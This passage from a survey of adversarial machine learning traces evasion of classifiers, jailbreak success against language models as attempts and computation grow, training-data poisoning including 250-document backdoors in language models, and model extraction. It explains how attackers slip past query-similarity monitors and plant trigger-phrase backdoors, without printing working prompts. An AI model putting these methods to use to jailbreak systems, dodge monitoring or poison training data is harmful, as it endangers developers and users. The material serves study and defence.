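Graham-Cumming's method has a weakness, which Lowd and Meek pointed out: if the filter blocks every test message, the spammer learns very little. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, turned the search for a passing message into a mathematical problem, which they called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels hostile (+) and one that it labels harmless (−). The attacker can submit further inputs and see the label of each, but not the classifier's weights. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse an input x is for the attacker than the input the attacker would ideally use. With c(x) for the classifier's label, the attacker tries to

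minimise a(x), subject to c(x) = −

Lowd and Meek considered a type of classifier vulnerable if the attacker could always get within a fixed factor of the lowest cost using a polynomial number of queries. A polynomial number grows like some fixed power of the number of features, instead of, say, doubling with every feature added.

Linear classifiers fail this test. When features can take any numerical value and the attacker's penalty for changing each one is proportional to the change, the attacker needs to change only one feature. Suppose an input scores 6 points above the threshold. One feature lowers the score by 2 points per unit at a penalty of 1, and another lowers it by 3 points per unit at a penalty of 2. The total penalty is 3 using only the first feature and 4 using only the second, and no mixture brings it below 3. The attacker does not know these numbers, but can find the better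 feature by changing each one in turn and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. This search can get as close to the lowest penalty as the attacker likes.

A word is either in a message or not, so the spammer can't search by repeatedly halving an interval. The spammer instead starts with a message that passes the filter and lists the changes that separate it from the intended advertisement. The spammer undoes any change the message doesn't need to pass, then looks for pairs of changes that a single new change can replace. Lowd and Meek proved that when neither step can shorten the list further, the message has fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this method on the same two kinds of Hotmail filter as in their good word study, with more than 250,000 features. Limiting the spammer to lists of English words made little difference, and they judged the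 number of queries reasonable because a spammer could send many at once.

In 2010, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *Classifier Evasion*, set out a more general version, the near-optimal evasion problem. They wrote the lowest cost at which any input passes a classifier f as

MAC(f, A) = the minimum of A(x) over all x that f labels harmless

where A is the attacker's cost function and MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The attacker has to find a passing input that costs no more than (1 + ε) times this minimum, for a chosen small number ε. The attacker knows which family the classifier belongs to, but not which member of the family it is.

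Their main results concern convex-inducing classifiers, which divide the input space into two regions, at least one of which is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do many anomaly detectors, such as one that accepts everything within a fixed distance of an average normal input.

The attacker can exploit this shape with a simple search. Suppose the hostile region is convex and an input's distance from the original is the total amount by which its features differ. With two features, the inputs at a distance of exactly 8 form a diamond around the original. At each of its four corners, one feature has changed by 8 and the other has stayed the same. The attacker queries the corners and finds one that passes. At a distance of 4, the classifier labels all four corners hostile. Because the hostile region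 is convex, it must contain the whole diamond, so nothing at a distance of 4 or less can pass. The attacker next tries a distance of 6 and keeps narrowing the gap.

This search never maps the rest of the boundary, so evasion can take fewer queries than reconstructing the classifier. Nelson and colleagues reported that evasion and reconstruction need the same number of queries for linear classifiers, but that reconstruction is strictly harder for convex-inducing classifiers in general. With D features and L = log(1/ε), the best method for a convex hostile region needed on the order of L + √L × D queries. When only the harmless region was convex, the best known method needed on the order of D⁵ queries.

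The researchers hoped such figures could also help the defender. They wrote that if every possible attacker would need an impractical number of queries, that would be "significant evidence of effective security". For a filter with 250,000 features, D⁵ is about 10²⁷, far more messages than anyone could send.

In 2011, Huang and colleagues explained why a figure like this might reassure a defender too much. Near-optimal evasion takes at least one query per word, even against a linear filter, and a spammer choosing among hundreds of thousands of words may not be able to make that many. But the spammer doesn't need a near-optimal message and can stop at the first one that gets past the filter and is close enough to the intended message. Huang and colleagues proposed asking how close an attacker could get with a fixed number of queries. They also pointed out that a spammer has to send actual emails,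 and some combinations of features don't correspond to any email.

The theorems do not cover neural networks, whose decision regions need not be convex. A small region that the network classifies as harmless could lie very close to the attacker's starting point without any practical search finding it. The attacker then has no guarantee of finding the input that needs the least change, but may easily find one that is good enough. The worst-case query counts were therefore a poor guide to the safety of later systems. The 2011 question about a fixed number of tries matches what researchers now measure on language models.

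### What secrecy is worth

Huang and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle and assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm. They then considered what else a designer could hide. The choice of features could stay secret, but many tasks use standard features, and an attacker can approximate unusual ones with simpler ones. Training data seemed the most realistic thing to protect. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly, but the group warned that defending only against that attacker may be too pessimistic.

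The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on what the classifier returns. Nelson and colleagues noted that if a linear classifier returns its score instead of just a label, an attacker can recover the whole classifier with D + 1 queries, because each score gives one equation in its D weights and one threshold. Something similar happened at Proofpoint, an email security company that attached its model's outputs to the headers of the messages it scanned. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails through the service, collected the outputs and trained their own model to imitate Proofpoint's. They then used their copy to design messages that would evade the original.

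Nelson and colleagues had listed as an open problem what an attacker could learn about a classifier by training another one on similar data and studying it offline. By 2018 the answer was fairly clear, and Papernot's *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) summarised it. The attacker sends chosen inputs to the hidden model, records its predictions and trains a substitute on them. The attacker can then use the substitute's gradients to find an input that fools it, and send that input to the hidden model. This often works because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes. An attack built on one model that also succeeds against another is said to transfer.

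Papernot concluded that keeping a design secret adds only limited security. Even without a substitute model, attackers may get the original from an insider who leaks it or by extracting it from a device that runs it. Eykholt and colleagues describe how a badly configured server at the facial recognition company Clearview AI exposed the company's source code and credentials. Anyone who found them could have downloaded information about the model.

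The early advice not to depend on a secret algorithm was therefore sound. But it was meant to protect against attackers who want to analyse the model, and much of the evidence from deployed systems concerns people who don't analyse it.

### Attackers who do not compute gradients

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attempts to evade a working detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Eykholt and colleagues report that the study found small traces of evasion, but none that used a published adversarial attack. The phishers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words. The study covered only one detector, so its findings may not apply to other kinds of crime, and it may have missed some attacks. Still, the phishers' methods resemble those of the early spammers much more than the gradient attacks that dominated research after 2013.

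In a tax fraud in China, which the same review dates to 2018, fraudsters used a deepfake app to turn photographs of real people into lifelike moving images. They then fed the images directly to a facial recognition system, using a phone modified to bypass its own camera. This let them create false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. They appear to have had unlimited attempts, so they could keep trying without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

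Eykholt and colleagues use such cases to argue that research has assumed attackers have more knowledge and access than is realistic. One of their examples is a 2023 paper on hospital staff who look at patient records without permission and hide it from a detector. The attacker, perhaps a nurse or doctor, has full access to the detection model and knows some or all of the hospital's access logs. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker must know roughly 25,000 of the week's accesses. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140. Anyone with the technical access the attack requires could probably bypass the detector altogether.

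Their second complaint is that published attacks often send a model a long series of nearly identical inputs, which a real service could notice. Eykholt and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier, running two standard attacks 100 times each. Without monitoring, both attacks succeeded every time, after an average of about 7 queries for the white-box attack and 63 for the black-box one. They then added a detector that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one was too similar. It caught the white-box attack in 59 trials and the black-box attack in 76. When the model had also been trained on adversarial examples, the detector caught the white-box attack in 93 trials and the black-box attack in 87.

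An attacker can respond by mixing in innocent queries. When the white-box attacker sent 35 rounds of them between hostile rounds, it beat the hardened model in 25 trials instead of 7, and longer gaps brought its success rate close to 100%. The extra queries take time and may cost money, and the attacker has to guess how far back the detector's memory goes. In 2010, Nelson and colleagues had already noted that repeated queries arouse suspicion and that attackers reduce the risk by opening several accounts or slowing down. They were right to treat queries as a burden on the attacker, which many later studies of evasion did not do.

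A series of similar queries is probably a weaker sign of an attack on a chatbot than on an image classifier. People often reword a question when they dislike the answer, so someone trying to find a jailbreak may look like an ordinary user for the first several tries.

### More tries and more computing

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how success against language models rises with the attacker's effort. They gave ten models 200 harmful requests from a standard test set, with up to ten attempts at each, and repeated the experiment ten times. A separate language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The risk after n attempts is

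R(n) = requests that have succeeded within n attempts / all requests

The same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation. Passing a text through a model takes about 2 × N × T arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, that is 1.4 trillion operations. In this comparison, the gradient attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 tests 128 candidate strings per attempt, so one attempt takes about 180 trillion operations. The other two attacks work without such a search. One has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the other disguises the request using ready-made methods chosen at random.

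The table shows the share of requests that succeeded within ten attempts. The figure in brackets is the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which the success rate first reached 50%.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting by a second model | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |
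| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after training on example answers | 31% (never) | 42% (never) | 50% (52) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, after all training | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

Between the small and the large Qwen2.5 model, the computation needed for a 50% success rate rose about twentyfold for gradient search but less than threefold for the disguises. An attacker who can choose will use the disguises, so the larger model gained much less protection than the gradient results suggest. None of these attacks needs much computation. A full gradient run over all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The totals include the judge's computation, which a person who reads the answers would not need.

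The Tulu 3 rows show that later training can make a model easier to attack. The version trained only on example answers resisted all three attacks better than the finished model. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the decline partly to later training that included few adversarial prompts. They tested only small models and did not adapt their attacks to particular defences, so these percentages do not measure how easily attackers could jailbreak the large commercial systems of December 2026.

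The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 2% chance of success per attempt would grow to 18% after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. A company that measured only single attempts would greatly underestimate what a persistent user could do. But this calculation is inaccurate when some requests are much harder than others. The easy ones succeed early, after which more attempts of the same kind may achieve very little. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which more computing power predictably made attacks more successful, but success levelled off in their own transfer experiment.

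### When the model is public

In that experiment, researchers used gradients to find strings that worked on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a model whose parameters the attacker could not see. After ten attempts, 15% of the requests had succeeded. The success rate rose quickly at first, then levelled off well below 50%. Gradient search run directly on the smaller Qwen3-4B had succeeded on 36% of requests. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that hiding the parameters gives some protection against gradient attacks. Hiding them does not protect against ready-made disguises, which need no access to the parameters and succeeded on 86% of requests to Qwen3-4B.

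An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has no such protection. The attacker has the finished model, not just the algorithm, and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. The developer cannot see the attempts, slow them down or close an account. If the attacker's real target is a closed service, they can practice on the open model first, and only the final prompts reach the company's monitoring.

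The early researchers were therefore right to distrust secrecy, though they overestimated how much knowledge an attacker needs for jailbreaks. Their query budget still applies to a closed service, where each attempt takes time and may attract attention. But a limit on attempts helps only if it is lower than the number an attacker needs. With the least demanding method in these tests, half the requests to most of the models succeeded within ten attempts.

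## Corrupting the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can change which inputs get past the model, instead of having to search for one that already does. A spam filter trained on corrupted data keeps misclassifying mail until someone retrains it on better data, whereas a spammer who evades a filter by adding words common in legitimate mail has to add them to every message. Early researchers wanted to know how much of the training data an attacker had to control, and they had two theoretical results to build on.

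### Two limits

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the older result in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). They worked in a framework called probably approximately correct learning. A learning algorithm succeeds in this framework if, with high probability, it finds a rule that errs on no more than a share ε of new examples. The attacker has complete control over a share β of the training examples, including their labels. As Barreno and colleagues explained in 2010, Kearns and Li showed that in general the attacker can prevent success if

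β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

The defender therefore has to keep the attacker's share below about 9.1% to keep errors below 10%, and just under 1% to keep errors below 1%.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two rules disagree on 10% of inputs, and a learning algorithm has only the training data to tell which rule is right. Of 1,000 training examples, 909 are honest and 91 come from the attacker. About 91 of the honest examples fall where the rules disagree and have labels that match the right rule. The attacker puts all 91 false examples in the same region with the opposite labels. The evidence is now evenly split, so the algorithm may pick the wrong rule, in which case it will err on 10% of new inputs.

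This limit applies to every algorithm, but it describes a worst case. It assumes that the attacker knows where the data are ambiguous, and real data may be less ambiguous. A particular filter can also fail when the share of bad data is below the limit, because a fragile algorithm can fail with much less bad data than a good one. The measure of failure, ε, is an average over ordinary inputs, so a model that behaves badly only on one very rare input can still have a very low ε.

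The second result concerns a deliberately simple detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. It draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats anything inside as normal. It then retrains on the inputs it has accepted. To get a hostile input outside the sphere accepted, an attacker sends harmless points at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest that input. The detector accepts them, and its centre shifts slightly towards the hostile input.

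Each shift is smaller than the one before. If the average already contains n points, one more point at the edge moves it by 1/(n + 1) of a radius. Starting from 1,000 clean points, the first attack point moves the centre by about a thousandth of a radius, and the six-thousandth moves it by only a seventh as much. The sum of these steps grows like a logarithm. To move the centre by D radii from a start of N clean points, the attacker therefore needs at least

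M = N(e^D − 1)

points. With N = 1,000, that is 1,718 points for one radius, 6,389 for two and 19,086 for three.

This model gives the attacker some unrealistic advantages. The attacker knows the detector's exact state and supplies every point after the first N, whereas in practice ordinary traffic would also arrive and pull the centre back. But the model also favours the defender, because old points keep their full weight and make the centre hard to move. A detector that discarded last month's data would lose most of that protection. To shift the centre by more than one radius, the attacker also has to spread the points over more than one retraining. Barreno and colleagues chose this detector because they could analyse it exactly, and did not present it as the state of the art.

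The two results differ in almost every assumption, but in both, the number of false examples an attacker needs grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. A defender could reasonably have concluded that a larger training set was safer.

### Worms with decoys

A computer worm spreads by sending copies of itself to vulnerable machines, and some worms scramble most of their bytes in each copy to avoid recognition. A few byte strings have to stay the same, or the copy can't break in. Polygraph, a system from 2005, collected samples of a worm and looked for these fixed strings. One of its learning methods produced a signature that listed every string found in all the samples. The signature blocked any traffic that contained all of them.

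Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) how a worm's author could exploit this by adding strings the worm does not need, called red herrings. In one version of the attack, every early copy contains all of the red herrings, so the signature requires all of them. Later copies leave one out and go undetected. When the system eventually captures one of these copies, it removes that red herring from the signature, and the worm then drops another. With 400 red herrings, the signature is useless until the system has removed all 400.

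A simpler version requires no contact with the defender. Each copy carries each of α decoys with probability p. After the system has seen s samples, about αpˢ decoys have happened to appear in all of them and so remain in the signature. A new copy gets through unless it contains every one of those, which gives an expected miss rate of

F(s) = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 decoys and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 52% of copies after 200 samples. Newsome and colleagues checked the formula by putting decoys in the 800 bytes of padding in a real web server exploit, and the measured miss rates matched.

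They then modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with the defender watching 1,000 internet addresses and distributing every new signature instantly. Against a worm without decoys, the defender needed five samples, by which time the worm had infected 4,990 machines, or about 0.5%. A worm that dropped its decoys one by one infected 330,000 machines, and the random version infected 305,000. The outbreak was hypothetical, but a real one might have been worse, because the assumption of instant distribution favoured the defender.

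Every sample in these attacks was a worm and the system had labelled it as one, so a defender who checked all the labels would have found nothing wrong. The decoy attack differs in this way from the Kearns and Li model, in which the attacker can mislabel samples.

Polygraph's other main method, a naive Bayes classifier, resisted the decoys because it set its threshold using innocent traffic, which the decoys did not affect. Newsome and colleagues found another attack, in which the worm's author picks a set of strings that usually occur together in some uncommon kind of legitimate request and puts a few of them in each copy of the worm. The classifier learns that each string is a sign of a worm. It then gives a legitimate request that contains the whole set a higher score than the worm itself, so the defender must either block those requests or let the worm through.

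### A dictionary in the spam folder

In the best-known poisoning experiment of the period, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes spam filter (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008). They assumed that the attacker could get email into the training data, but that the filter would always learn it, correctly, as spam. The attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers.

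Their dictionary attack carries out the Berkeley group's example of a causative availability attack, in which padded spam turns the filter against ordinary words, and puts tens of thousands of such words in each message. Leaving aside a correction for words with few examples, SpamBayes scored a word as follows:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

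If a filter is trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, a rare word that appears in 20 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages has a score of 0.2, which points to legitimate mail. Training on 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.84. The same number of attack messages barely changes the score of a common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages, from 0.33 to 0.35, because 101 is small compared with the 3,000 messages that already contain it. Any given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but that email will probably contain several rare words, as Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2011.

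In the experiment, the attacker added 101 messages to 10,000, about 1% of the total. When the attack used the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussion posts, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". Using an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. In a later test with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, Barreno and colleagues found that the attack using words from discussion posts made the filter send 24% of legitimate mail to the spam folder and mark another 29% "unsure".

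The 1% figure is a little misleading because each attack message was enormous. When Nelson and colleagues raised the attacker's share to 2% of messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so the attacker controlled most of the data by token count. They acknowledged this and noted that smaller messages would probably be harder to detect.

Their focused attack aimed to make the filter block one particular email that had not yet arrived. For example, a contractor could try to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam full of the rival's name, products and staff. In a test with 20 target emails, the attacker added 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter misclassified it in 60% of cases. This attack is harder to notice because the rest of the victim's mail arrives as usual. A screening method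 that removed every dictionary message missed most of the focused ones.

### Traffic, digits and a single bad example

Poisoning also worked on systems that use no labels. Huang and colleagues described an attack on a detector that monitored Abilene, a large research network, for floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Each week the detector learned the main patterns in which traffic on the network's links rose and fell together, and it raised an alarm when traffic departed from those patterns. Before the flood, the attacker sent extra traffic in irregular amounts along the same route, and the detector came to treat large swings there as normal.

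An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry and raised the average load on the links by 10% for a week increased the chance that the later flood would escape detection from 3.67% to 28%. A slower version of the attack ran for many weeks, with the extra traffic growing by 1% to 15% a week. Before each retraining, the detector removed traffic it classified as abnormal, but it did so using the previous week's model, so small increases got through and shifted what the next model treated as normal. Growth of 5% or more a week greatly raised the miss rate within a few weeks. Slower growth took much longer and was harder to notice.

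This is the moving sphere of 2006 in a more realistic setting. An important difference is that the detector retrained only on the previous week's data, so older data did not accumulate and keep it from shifting.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) took the idea of choosing bad data carefully to its extreme. The classifier had to tell two handwritten digits apart after training on 100 examples. The attacker added one more example with a wrong label, and a computer adjusted its pixels to do as much harm as possible. Writing x_c for the added example and f for the classifier that results from training on it, the attacker tries to

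maximise L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

where the sum runs over a separate set of digits x_k with correct labels y_k of +1 or −1. The sum is large when the classifier gets many of them wrong or only barely right. The difficulty is that f changes whenever x_c does. The attack handles this by working out how the trained classifier responds to a tiny change in the example, taking a small step in the most harmful direction and then updating the classifier before the next step.

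In the runs shown in the paper, the one bad example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An unadjusted digit with the wrong label did much less harm. The adjusted digits looked like blends; for instance, a 7 labelled as a 1 had gained a straighter foot.

The attacker in this experiment knew all of the training data, which the paper calls "generally, an unrealistic assumption", and could choose the bad example's label. The classifier also had only 100 examples of 784 pixels each, so it had little clean data to offset the bad example. The result shows how fragile a small training set can be, but is weak evidence about a large one. The paper better predicted how attackers would corrupt training data. It observed that an attacker usually can't access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, because defenders collect malware samples from public websites and decoy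 machines.

### Buying a piece of the web

Companies that train language models gather data in much the same way, on a far larger scale. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated what it would cost to tamper with such data. Some large collections of captioned images consisted only of lists of web addresses, from which users downloaded the pictures themselves. Some of the domain names had since expired and were for sale. The researchers calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have bought enough of them for $60 to control 0.01% of either of two popular collections.

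Their other route was Wikipedia, which model developers usually take from periodic copies of the whole site. An editor who knows when the next copy is due can make a change just before it, and the change stays in the copy even if volunteers revert it minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public dataset for training language models.

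These figures apply to particular datasets at a particular time, and anyone who maintains such a list can close the first route by recording what each file looked like. The figures showed that an outsider could cheaply place text in a training set, but not whether a few hundredths or tenths of a percent of the data would affect a large model. A widely cited experiment from 2024 had planted backdoors with 0.1% of the training data. For a large model that is a great deal of text, and the amount would grow with the training set.

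### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the percentage was the right measure. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

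Each poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 already indicated a noticeable decline in the quality of the text.

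One hundred poisoned documents failed to install the backdoor in any model, but 250 were enough for all of them, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of what other text it had been trained on by then.

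The table shows how much this differs from a threat model stated as a percentage of the training data. It compares 250 poisoned documents with the number that would make up 0.1% of the data, assuming each document is 1,680 tokens long, the average in the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
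| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets make their work harder, and the largest models are the safest. If they need a fixed number of documents, larger training sets give no protection and may help them, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect their pages. An organisation that had assessed the risk by assuming 0.1% of the data was poisoned would have been preparing for an attacker with about 600 times as many documents as were needed to attack the largest model in the study.

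The finding does not contradict Kearns and Li. Their limit concerns average error on ordinary inputs, and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can do as well as a clean one by that measure. The SpamBayes experiment suggests why diluting the poison with clean data fails. Legitimate mail protected common words, which appeared in thousands of messages, but hardly protected rare ones. A trigger phrase is the extreme case of a rare word, so no amount of added clean text shows the model what should follow it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

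Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. One continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Others poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, creating a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

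The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger ones. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn. Earlier research found it harder to plant behaviour such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, and nobody knows whether the number of documents needed for those stays fixed too. The researchers did not tune the models with the gibberish backdoor into assistants, though that tuning might remove the backdoor. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They also added the documents to the training data themselves, so the study does not show that 250 web pages would survive a company's filters.

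Anthropic regards the last of these as the attacker's main difficulty. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer, so the exact number of poisoned documents matters less than access. Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first. As in the game that Huang and colleagues described, training starts only after the attacker has tampered with the data, so the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker's last chance to change anything. This advantage is real only if the defender can find a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions, or guess a phrase that could be anything.

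### Outside the laboratory

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the most often cited case, but it is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests. Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company said that some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts, though, were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, which involves no learning, and Microsoft did not say in its explanation how much of the rest came from anything Tay had learned.

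A clearer case comes from spam filtering. *Attacks against Machine Learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein of Google, describes at least four large attempts, between late November 2017 and early 2018, to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting great quantities of spam as legitimate. Huang and colleagues had come close to predicting this. They thought it unrealistic for an attacker to get spam labelled as legitimate in a small organisation, where the people doing the labelling want the filter to work. But they added in a footnote that the situation "changes dramatically" with web-based mail, because many of the users may be malicious. The spammers wanted to get spam delivered, whereas the Berkeley group's own experiments on SpamBayes had tried to block legitimate mail.

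The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, puts out millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so several researchers suspected that it was aimed at the software that collects training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, got a much lower figure, about 5% of replies. They found that chatbots mostly cited the network when asked about subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. This suggests that the chatbots found the claims by searching the web when asked, not through training. A false page found this way can mislead a user without changing the model, but from the outside it is difficult to distinguish this from corrupted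 training data.

The early researchers described a real danger, and they correctly predicted that attackers would supply data instead of breaking into databases. Barreno and colleagues were also right that spammers' known attacks were mostly evasion. Evasion seems to be more common than poisoning for language models too, since jailbreaks happen every day and well-documented poisoning is rare. Barreno and colleagues also judged that poisoning could do more harm, but this remains unproven. There is no clear public case of an outsider using web pages to plant a backdoor in a major company's model.

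Early work on poisoning was less successful in anticipating backdoors, the form of attack that now causes the most concern. Much of it tried to make a classifier worse in general, which does get harder as honest data accumulate, but a backdoor doesn't affect general performance. The nearest early relative is probably the red herring attack, in which a worm's author teaches the system to rely on a meaningless string and then removes it. Someone who plants a backdoor instead teaches the model to react to a meaningless string and then supplies it.

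The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for evasion. When spam gets past a filter, the recipient can see it. A backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the trigger, so a model could contain one for as long as it is in use without its developer finding out.

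## Copying models and extracting their training data

Each answer from a model reveals a little about it, and someone who collects enough answers may learn its parameters or something about its training data. Spammers probed filters this way to evade them, but an attacker may also want the information itself, since a model may have been expensive to train and its training data may include medical records or private letters.

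The Berkeley group came close to this idea in 2006 but did not develop it. Barreno and colleagues wrote that an attacker who knows the learning algorithm might need only "a few well-chosen probes" to work out a system's state. They remarked in passing that the decision boundary might reveal something about the training set, and noted that how the boundary was constructed might itself be a secret. They did not discuss who would want either kind of information. Their closing list of open problems includes whether the information a learner leaks can be bounded, but they wanted to limit how well an attacker could approximate the learner's state, since knowing that state makes other attacks easier.

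In 2011, Huang and colleagues made privacy attacks a category of their own. They described an exploratory version, in which the attacker probes a released model, and a causative version, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples and uses them to make the system reveal others. Most of the theory came from outside their field, from statisticians and database researchers who had long studied how to publish totals and averages without exposing the people behind them.

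### Differential privacy

The defence that Huang and colleagues presented was differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others had introduced in 2006. It applies to any procedure M that takes a database D and releases something computed from it, such as an average or a trained classifier. M must include some randomness. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one row, for example one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every possible output t,

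log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

A small ε means that changing one person's record hardly changes what M is likely to release. Suppose an observer thinks two possible values of a record are equally likely. If ε is 0.1, seeing the output can raise the observer's confidence in one of them from 50% to at most 52.5%. If ε is 2, the maximum is 88%.

The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise. In a database of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, changing one number moves the average by at most 0.001. To get an ε of 0.1, M adds random noise with a typical size of 0.001/0.1, or 0.01. A larger database needs less noise, because each record has less influence on the average.

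Huang and colleagues tested the idea in theory against an attacker who knows every row of the database except one and has unlimited computing power. The attacker simulates M for each possible value of the missing row and checks which simulation best matches the real outputs. If ε is small enough, the differences between the simulations are smaller than the attacker's sampling error, and the attack will probably fail. This protection holds only while the number of queries grows more slowly than the database, and it makes the output less accurate. For support vector machines, Huang and colleagues had shown that no method can achieve certain combinations of privacy and accuracy.

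### Solving for the parameters

By 2016, companies were renting out trained models and charging for each prediction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that customers could copy some of these models almost exactly. Their simplest attack worked on logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability p. Reversing that last step gives

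log [ p / (1 − p) ] = w·x + b

where x is the customer's input, w the list of weights and b a constant. Each query therefore gives one linear equation. Take a model with two features. If it returns 0.50 for the input (0, 0), then b is 0. If it returns 0.88 for (1, 0), the first weight is about 2, and if it returns 0.27 for (0, 1), the second is about −1. Three queries have revealed the whole model.

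Tramèr and colleagues copied a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits. It had 650 parameters, and copying it took 650 queries and little more than a minute. The calculation was the one Nelson and colleagues had described in 2010 for a classifier that returns its score. Returning only a label, without probabilities, made copying harder but did not prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that a customer with a copy no longer has to pay for predictions, a motive the Berkeley papers had not discussed.

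Large language models have far too many parameters for anyone to solve for them all in this way, but their last layer has a weakness of its own. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 scores, called logits, each time it chooses the next token. It computes them from a much shorter list of numbers, its hidden state, which may have only a few thousand entries:

z = W h

The model computes its list of logits, z, by multiplying its final layer W, a table of numbers with one row per token, by the hidden state h. Every z is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of W, whatever the prompt, so the logits cannot take arbitrary values.

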